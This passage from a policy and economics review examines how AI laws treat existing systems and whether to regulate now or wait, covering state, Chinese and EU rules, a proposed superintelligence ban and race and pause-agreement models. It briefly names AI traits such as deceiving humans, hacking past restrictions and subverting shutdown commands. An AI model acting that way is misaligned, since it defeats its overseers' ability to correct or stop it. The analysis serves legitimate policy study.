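A regulator can avoid the question of when a system came out by regulating its use. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, however old the software is. These businesses must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Those already using the technology this way must comply by 1 January 2027, and those that start later must comply as soon as they start.

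The same agency gave businesses until 31 December 2027 to complete risk assessments for risky kinds of data processing that they were already doing before 2026 and continue to do.

These rules have a large gap unrelated to dates. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the tool's ranking, actually reviews it along with other information and has the authority to reject it, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. An employer could avoid them by keeping an old tool unchanged and adding such a recruiter. Whether this helps applicants depends on how carefully the recruiter reviews the rankings.

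China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services also impose continuing duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who provides generative AI services to the public in China, with no exemption for services already running. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities.

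The reference to further training is unusual because it makes changing the deployed model part of the ordinary duty. An earlier draft gave providers three months to do this, but the final version dropped the time limit. Much of what counts as illegal content in China is political speech, so the Measures are not a good model of public protection in other respects. They do show that a legislature can write a duty to repair into a rule for existing services, at least where the provider hosts the model. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

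### Colorado's delays

Colorado passed one of the first broad AI laws in the United States in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the law was due to take effect in February 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to 30 June. Before June, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin attributes the change to worries about over-regulation and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act as one sign of them. If that is right, the EU's postponement made Colorado's easier to defend, though a law firm's summary is weak evidence of the legislators'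 motives.

Colorado's weaker law is nevertheless stricter than the EU's on systems already in use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law applies to consequential decisions made on or after its start date. A tool bought in 2024 is covered the first time it materially influences such a decision in 2027.

Suppose a Colorado employer starts using a hiring tool in March 2026 and keeps it for five years. The law would have covered all 60 months under its original February start date, but with the delay to January 2027 it covers only the last 50. Suppose also that a private employer in the EU buys a newly released tool in March 2027 and uses it for five years without significant changes. The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover none of those 60 months, because the cut-off for the exemption moved along with the start date.

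The 50-month figure depends on Colorado being able to enforce the law. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the original statute in federal court. LawFuel reported that, as of June 2026, a stay on enforcement also covered the replacement statute and would last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished writing its detailed rules. The law therefore applies from January 2027, but enforcement could start a good deal later.

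### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have had a greater effect than any of these delays. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The moratorium would have paused state rules for ten years, and its lasting effect would have depended on how each state law was written. A law like Colorado's, which covers decisions, could have applied afterward to every system still in use. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model, so models released during the moratorium would never have needed one.

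Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain that state rules conflict. A developer must already report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and other states may set different deadlines. A single federal rule would fix that, but the moratorium would have removed the conflicting state duties without creating a common one.

Federal efforts to block state AI laws continued after the vote. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. In Congress, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* would impose a temporary moratorium on state AI laws. Congress Docket (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to many committees in December 2025. A rival bill, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA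 AI Act*, combines national uniformity with a duty of care that covers the operation of AI platforms as well as their design. That duty would presumably extend to old models. In the meantime, state laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far more drastic than any of these laws. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need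 a charter.

The bill's separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters most for existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first example is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is hacking past restrictions. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, self-modification and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

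Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. One could debate whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it.

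"Automate the process of research" could be read narrowly to mean automating the whole process, with no people involved, and a court might prefer that reading because the statute carries prison sentences. That reading would not narrow the other traits, and practically any chatbot can deceive a person if instructed to. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the pause and the ban on precursor traits are separate provisions, so a model could be exempt from the pause and still be illegal under the ban. Reason is probably right that the ban, as written, would cover leading models now in use.

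It is less clear what would happen to those models. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. This suggests that a model with a precursor trait could be kept if the trait were removed. Removing a capability, like unlearning training data, is hard to do well, and the sponsors do not explain how a company would do it.

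A company that holds a banned model could be guilty of possessing it before the department that would supervise its repair exists, and the sponsors' summary mentions neither a grace period nor an exemption for models already released. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The ban on possession would also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

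The sponsors would reply that they intend the ban to be this broad. If a model in use today can help build a more dangerous successor, exempting it because it came out early would defeat the ban's purpose. That position is coherent, but it requires a procedure for shutting down or repairing existing models, which is the least developed part of the proposal.

None of this is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since described a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress.

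### When a rule for old systems is retroactive

Most rules that cover old systems are not legally retroactive, though they can seem unfair because companies built those systems before they knew about the rules.

The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment by a co-worker. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law allowing damages for such claims. Landgraf asked for them, but the Supreme Court refused. It first looked for a clear instruction from Congress to apply the new law to earlier conduct, and found none. It then considered whether doing so would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct or add duties to completed transactions. Courts presume that Congress did not intend a law with any of these effects to apply backwards.

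The Court added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets plans. It gave the example of a gambling ban, which harms someone who has already begun to build a casino but is still prospective because it governs only future gambling.

*Landgraf* is a presumption about what Congress meant, so Congress can override it by writing clearly. The limit on criminal law is firmer, because the Constitution forbids punishing an act that was legal when the person did it. Even this would not protect somebody who kept a banned model. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925) the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol, as applied to a man who had bought his legally before the ban. The state was punishing him for keeping it afterwards. (A company that had to destroy a model worth billions would surely demand compensation, which is a different constitutional question.)

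EU law reaches a similar result through the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations. In *Racke* (1979) the Court of Justice held that a measure may take effect from a date before its publication only exceptionally, where its purpose demands it and it duly respects the legitimate expectations of those concerned. But a new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of an existing situation. In *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002) the Court applied a ban on discrimination to the remaining term of a contract that a Polish language assistant had signed before the ban took effect. A business cannot normally expect the law to stay as it is, unless an authority has given it precise assurances.

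As a rough guide, a law that fined the hiring tool's vendor for choosing poor training data in 2025, when no rule forbade it, would be retroactive, but a law requiring employers to supervise the tool whenever they use it in 2028 would not. A duty on the vendor to repair copies it sold outright in 2025 is harder to classify because it adds an obligation to a completed sale. Lawmakers can often avoid that difficulty by placing the duty on the employer, or on the vendor's future sales and support.

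This makes some exemptions much easier to defend than others. The Product Liability Directive's cut-off has a strong legal justification, because applying stricter liability to a product sold years ago would change the terms of a finished transaction. The AI Act's exemption for a tool that its maker is still selling in 2029 has little legal justification, so its defenders have to rely on policy reasons, which a later legislature is free to weigh differently.

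| Instrument | Treatment of existing systems | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency reports | Release-triggered | Models from before 2026, until substantially modified |
| SB 53, frameworks and incidents | Continuing duty on the developer | Smaller harms; accidents the developer never discovers |
| California training-data law | Catch-up deadline, 1 January 2026 | Systems from before 2022 |
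| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as SB 53 | Largely as SB 53 |
| Product Liability Directive | Grandfathering; 1985 directive still applies | Products from before the cut-off, until substantially modified |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Grandfathering for design and repair; continuing duty to report | Unrepaired flaws in older products; most purely online services |
| California automated-decision rules | Continuing duty from 1 January 2027 | Decisions with real human review |
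| China's 2023 measures | Continuing duty on the service | AI not offered to the public in China |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Continuing duty for decisions from 1 January 2027 | Earlier decisions; possibly later ones while the court's stay lasts |
| Sanders-Casar bill (not law) | Ban on possession and use; supervised removal of capabilities | Systems without a precursor trait and below the threshold |

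## Economic theory on whether to regulate now or wait

A legislature has to decide when a rule should start and whether it should cover what people already use. Economists have studied both decisions for about fifty years, mostly for forests, floods and power stations. A few have recently applied the same methods to AI.

The first argument for waiting is that people know little about a new technology. *Radical Optionality* describes the wait-and-see view, which rests partly on governments' poor record with new technologies, where the benefits of regulation often fail to outweigh the damage. Its supporters compare calls for AI regulation with earlier calls to regulate nuclear power, which arguably deprived the world of a lot of cheap, clean electricity. They would rather enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards in the meantime.

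They also worry that a bad rule will last. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, a newsletter essay, argues for example that the drawbacks of the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, were obvious almost from the beginning, but that politicians have only recently tried to reform it.

Waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns both by developing a technology, which is risky because nobody can undo it, and by letting time pass, which has a drawback because people are impatient. The paper concludes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because building them could have been too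 risky even though it turned out well.) The paper still supports speed limits in principle, since going slowly now preserves the option to stop later.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value that option. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. As an invented example, suppose logging a forest is worth 60, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. The standing forest is worth 50 on average, so a government that had to make a permanent decision today should log it.

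But suppose the government will learn the forest's true value next year and loses nothing by waiting. Then it can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. The extra 20 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD also credits Claude Henry, who published a similar result in 1974. Waiting has this value even if the government is not especially averse to risk, because it can log the forest later but cannot restore it after logging.

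This result is easy to misapply to AI because "waiting" can mean opposite things. Arrow and Fisher's government waits by leaving the forest alone. When lawmakers postpone an AI rule, companies keep releasing systems, which is more like allowing logging while the study is still under way. If some of the harm from those systems is permanent, the 1974 result is an argument against postponing the rule.

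The same reasoning can count against a rule, because the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. The OECD's example is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A company that builds a record-keeping system to comply with an AI law cannot get the money back if lawmakers repeal the law, and a start-up that closes because of the law probably will not reopen. If the law is also hard to repeal, waiting to pass it has a quasi-option value.

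Lawmakers have to compare two irreversible things, and the comparison depends partly on speed. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses a climate example in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how sensitive the climate is. It concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may arrive quickly. For AI, the equivalent comparison is between how fast regulators learn and how fast the number of systems beyond their reach grows.

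The case for waiting also depends on what regulators expect to learn. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the government finds out how much is at stake. The EU's sixteen-month delay could bring a different benefit by allowing time for better standards, which would make compliance cheaper.

### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems.

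In a simplified case where the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's current output with the new and old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with it. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses: the old output it gives up, plus the damage over and above what the new technology produces. (Damage is δ times that output, ρ is the discount rate, and the two *g*s are growth rates.)

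Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, among other plausible values, a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with the new technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

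A better technology spreads more slowly here because of the last term in the formula. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, each unit of permanent net damage counts as about 71 if it grows at 2.6 per cent, but as 500 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it makes being stuck with a harmful one about seven times worse. It slows adoption only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

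Companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a use such as spreading disinformation can be profitable for a platform and terrible for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while leaving the others free. The EU's postponement did something closer to the reverse, because the rules it delayed were the ones for high-risk uses. (The AI Act regulates those uses and does not generally ban them, so the comparison is loose.)

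Acemoglu and Lensman's model also gives a rough estimate of how much regulators could learn by waiting. On their numbers, sixteen months without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to about 19, and twenty years would lower it to about 8. Regulators can learn faster in other ways, such as testing systems and investigating complaints, but someone has to do that work.

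Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Supporters of waiting would probably attack this assumption first, because much of what people know about chatbots comes from using them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

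### A limit that moves

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume the opposite, that learning comes from development itself and that the developer learns in private. In their model, the regulator does not know what the developer will find out, or how quickly. Whatever the evidence, the developer wants to take development at least as far as the regulator would like, perhaps because others would bear some of the harm. Nobody can reverse the research once it is done.

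Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best result in the worst case. That policy charges the developer a fixed fee at the start and nothing more as development continues, and it sets a hard limit on how far development can go. Below the limit, the developer is free to stop in response to bad news. The regulator would want to stop then too, because the developer is the keener of the two to continue. At the limit, every developer has to stop, because the regulator cannot tell a developer with strong evidence of safety from one with weak evidence.

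The limit protects against what the paper calls weak optimism. Each stage without an accident makes the developer a little more confident, enough to continue but not enough to reassure a regulator who could see the same evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the developer's losses from a harmful technology grow in proportion to development, while society's grow faster. A single mildly encouraging signal then leads the developer to go as far as it can, and without a rule, society's loss is unbounded.

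If the regulator is also learning, the best policy is to move the limit as its beliefs change. This suggests that a regulator worried about locking in a bad rule can set a limit early and revise it, instead of waiting until it knows the right one. This approach depends on the regulator's ability to revise the limit, which critics of the 1970 environmental law doubt. A limit designed for the worst case will also sometimes stop a technology that everyone would have been glad to have.

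*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the related problem of when to pause for safety research. It finds that doing the research first is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over to later models. Postponing it can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early lessons would have become outdated, and even then the risks in the meantime may outweigh the gain.

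### When an exemption is efficient

None of this settles whether a rule should exempt existing products. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) gives the best economic argument for exempting them. A firm that replaces a safety device it already has with a better one pays the full price of the new device but gets only the additional benefit.

In Shavell's example, a firm's old device keeps the risk of an accident at 7 per cent. If an accident turns out to cost $700,000 and a new $20,000 device would cut the risk to 5 per cent, switching would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the firm should be exempt. But if an accident turns out to cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4 per cent, switching would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, and the firm should have to switch. The case for an exemption is stronger when an old factory would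 be expensive to refit and weaker when the old device is expensive to maintain.

The argument applies only to precautions that last. Shavell observes that nobody exempts drivers from a new speed limit because they learned to drive under the old one. A hiring tool's training data and design are durable, but an employer's supervision of the tool is not, since the employer has to pay for it every month in any case. The AI Act exempts the employer from both kinds of duty, but Shavell's reasoning supports an exemption only for the durable kind.

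There are other reasons to doubt that the argument applies to the hiring tool. If a firm took no precautions before, making it comply brings the full reduction in harm, and only the cost of refitting can justify an exemption. A software vendor, unlike a factory owner, can also redesign a tool once and supply the new version to every customer. The case for an exemption weakens as the vendor sells more copies.

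Shavell criticises exemptions with no time limit, such as those for old American power plants. Old equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and new controls improve, so an exemption that made sense at first gradually stops making sense. Ending the exemption when the owner modifies the plant also has a drawback, because a factory owner might decide not to build a staff cafeteria if the work would count as a modification.

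### What firms do when they expect an exemption

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, considers how firms act before the law changes, when they may expect to be exempt, and argues that uncertainty about government is in many ways like any other business uncertainty. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of flood relief. If the government compensates flood victims, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and the government covers their losses in wet ones. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects to be exempt from a future ban will make too much of a product that might prove hazardous. A manufacturer that expects no exemption will make less of it the more likely it is to be hazardous.

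Kaplow also compares ways of softening a new law. Compensation is better than grandfathering in one respect, because it stops the hazardous product at once, while grandfathering lets existing producers continue. A delay that gives the same amount of relief is worse than either, because new investment also escapes the law. Kaplow adds in a footnote that this escape can be especially large if the law also exempts whatever arrives before the start date, since firms may hurry to qualify. Twenty-three years later, the EU combined a delay with such an exemption.

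Kaplow would often prefer a partial rule now to a full rule later, because the first steps of a reform tend to do the most good. On that view, the EU might have postponed only the duties that need a technical standard and applied the others in August 2026.

Shavell agrees in his article that firms may enter a market early to gain exempt status, and concludes that exemptions are efficient less often than in the basic model. He and Kaplow disagree mainly about how to treat firms caught by surprise. Kaplow expects private insurance and widely spread share ownership to cover most of that risk. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because one new law affects many firms at once, and that new standards should therefore be somewhat weaker than they otherwise would be. His argument is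 more persuasive for a small software vendor than for a large corporation with thousands of shareholders, and it supports a weaker standard more than a permanent exemption.

Kaplow's conclusion depends on the new law being a good one. If a government bans something useful, it does harm when firms anticipate the ban and hold back. (Kaplow later admitted to some "excessive exuberance or carelessness" in the 1986 article.) A good law may also need an exemption to pass at all, although an exemption can just as easily win support for a bad law.

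### An illustration with invented numbers

An example combines the value of learning with the unreachable share. Suppose a suspected harm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and waiting will reveal whether it is. If lawmakers regulate now and the harm is not real, the unneeded rule costs 10. If they wait and the harm is real, people suffer harm of 5 during the wait, and the systems released in that time could cause another 40 afterwards. The later rule prevents all of that 40 except the unreachable share, *u*.

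Regulating now has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × (5 + 40*u*). Waiting is therefore better when *u* is below about 0.46.

| Unreachable share | Cost of regulating now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.5 | Wait |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | Regulate now |
| 0.55 | 7 | 8.1 | Regulate now |

The shares of 0.55 and 0.25 come from the earlier invented example, where the first assumes an exemption for existing systems and the second assumes none. So the same delay can be sensible if the later rule will cover existing systems but a mistake if it will exempt them. Lawmakers could easily miss this if they decide on the delay before the exemption.

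The example assumes that waiting settles the question completely, that an early rule works as well as a late one, and that an early rule would not block any benefits from interim systems. It ignores the fact that the companies that save money by waiting are rarely the people harmed. It also treats the 40 as fixed. If companies rushed to release products before the cut-off and raised it to 60, waiting would be better only when *u* was below about 0.31.

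The result is even more sensitive to the probability that the harm is real. At 10 per cent, waiting is better whatever the unreachable share, but at 50 per cent it is better only if the share is below 0.125. Models like this can show which facts a decision depends on and where the answer changes, but someone has to supply the probability, and experts may disagree widely about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts differed by a factor of about 100.

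The models in this section also leave out rivalry, which race models include. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer, and Acemoglu and Lensman model one representative firm in each sector, so no firm in either model releases a product early for fear that a competitor will release one first.

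## Formal models of competition while no rule binds

A developer that spends longer on safety may lose to one that does not. A rule that binds both removes that worry, but until it takes effect, each has to guess how careful the other will be. Race models describe what happens during that delay if each developer pursues its own interest.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such competition in AI. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a skill level, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

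A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose safety level *s*, and neither knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s* to it, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects balance at *s* = 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its safety alone. The risk of disaster there is 50 per cent.

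Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If a rule held both to full safety, each would still win half the time, there would be no disasters, and the payoff would double to 0.5. Without the rule, neither team would stay at full safety, because if it cut safety slightly, its gain from a better chance of winning would be twice its loss from the added risk of disaster.

With *n* teams the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, and so does more enmity. Safety rises with µ, because skimping matters less when skill decides most races. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 1 and *e* = 1:

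| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

Information makes things worse here because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind risks losing its lead if it is careful.

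Extra teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. At µ = 10, the risk is about 0.5 per cent with five teams and about 1.3 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that respond to each other's choices. Both develop a technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Development brings profit but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

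If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition will not push the technology past the point where a firm would stop if it expected its rival to go no further. At that point, the extra risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too. Competition may still carry the technology further than a monopolist would take it.

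The ceiling can disappear if a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so if the delay is long enough, both may do better by racing until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, though, the delay would have to be about fifteen times the expected wait for the disaster.

Distrust does more damage. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because a firm then loses less by continuing until it has proof. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can make a plan to stop together unworkable before monitoring is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

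These results assume that firms that stop never restart. In practice firms can resume, and Fudenberg and Koh accept that the ceiling then no longer applies. The threat to resume could prolong a race or support an earlier stop. The results also assume that the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it. If finished systems stayed dangerous, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing, and a high but steady risk would not stop them.

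### Racing, pacing and the lag before release

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model by the same economists, in which two firms can speed up, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that research. Firms that *pace* keep level with safety research, and firms that *race* go at full speed.

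Whether firms race or pace depends on the hazard λ, roughly the rate at which disaster strikes during a race. Racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α, and pacing is one if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast a rival's progress lowers it. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, firms race when the hazard is below 0.5 and pace when it is above 1. Between those values, both are equilibria.

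The harm from having no rule depends on the hazard level. When the hazard is low, a rule would have to restrain firms against their own interest. When it is high, firms would pace without a rule. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but each races if it expects the other to. A rule could help there just by leading each firm to expect the other to pace, so delaying it could do harm even though neither firm prefers racing.

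The key assumption is that each firm sees the other's progress. Companies usually have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race in secret during that lag. If the lag is a year and safety research halves the speed of development, the firm gains the equivalent of half a year of full-speed development before its rival finds out.

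So a longer lag does make breaking the agreement more attractive. At a low hazard pacing fails whatever the lag, and at a high one it survives any lag. In the middle there is a longest lag that pacing can survive, which grows with the danger. With the values above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, it is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. (The units are arbitrary, but the second lag is about seven times the first.)

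A duty triggered by a model's release, such as the transparency report in California's SB 53, comes after the lag and cannot shorten it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and track models before release.

### How much the prize speeds up a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how long three competing labs would take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each lab may use for research, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

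The difference comes from what each side demands in return for waiting. A common rule accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing lab requires a reduction of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second, which is ten times as large, is the pull of the prize.

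More labs make this worse. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ to produce that share. The model can therefore show what a race of that speed implies, but not whether labs will race that fast. When the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent. The calculation leaves out what the public would gain from getting better AI sooner, so the 69 months are not a recommendation.

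One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the level the rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It includes safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model the labs keep racing. The audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to put more effort into safety.

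### The time left to answer a breach

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause. The leader is six months ahead. If it halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Those 12 months are the leader's time to respond, and they shrink during the pause even though the gap in capability stays the same. Both countries keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

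A shorter response time requires more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by the rate at which it would uncover a secret programme, and calculates that deterrence requires a rate per month of at least 0.383 divided by the response time in months. Neither country will accept a rate above 0.0556 per month, because the agreement's burdens would then outweigh its benefits. The agreement therefore holds only if the response time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

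| Month of the pause | Response time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement fails after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the agreement fails earlier, after month 10.9. Similar rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

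The direction of this result is more reliable than the dates. Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the choice of values the countries place on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive, because the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. Time runs out in the model only because computing power grows, so by the same logic an agreement that also froze the supply of chips would prevent this.

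Gan models treaties between countries, but a legislature that postpones a rule may have a similar problem. If it plans to act when a company breaks a voluntary promise, it will have less time to act in the second year of waiting than in the first, even if the company's public models look no stronger.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

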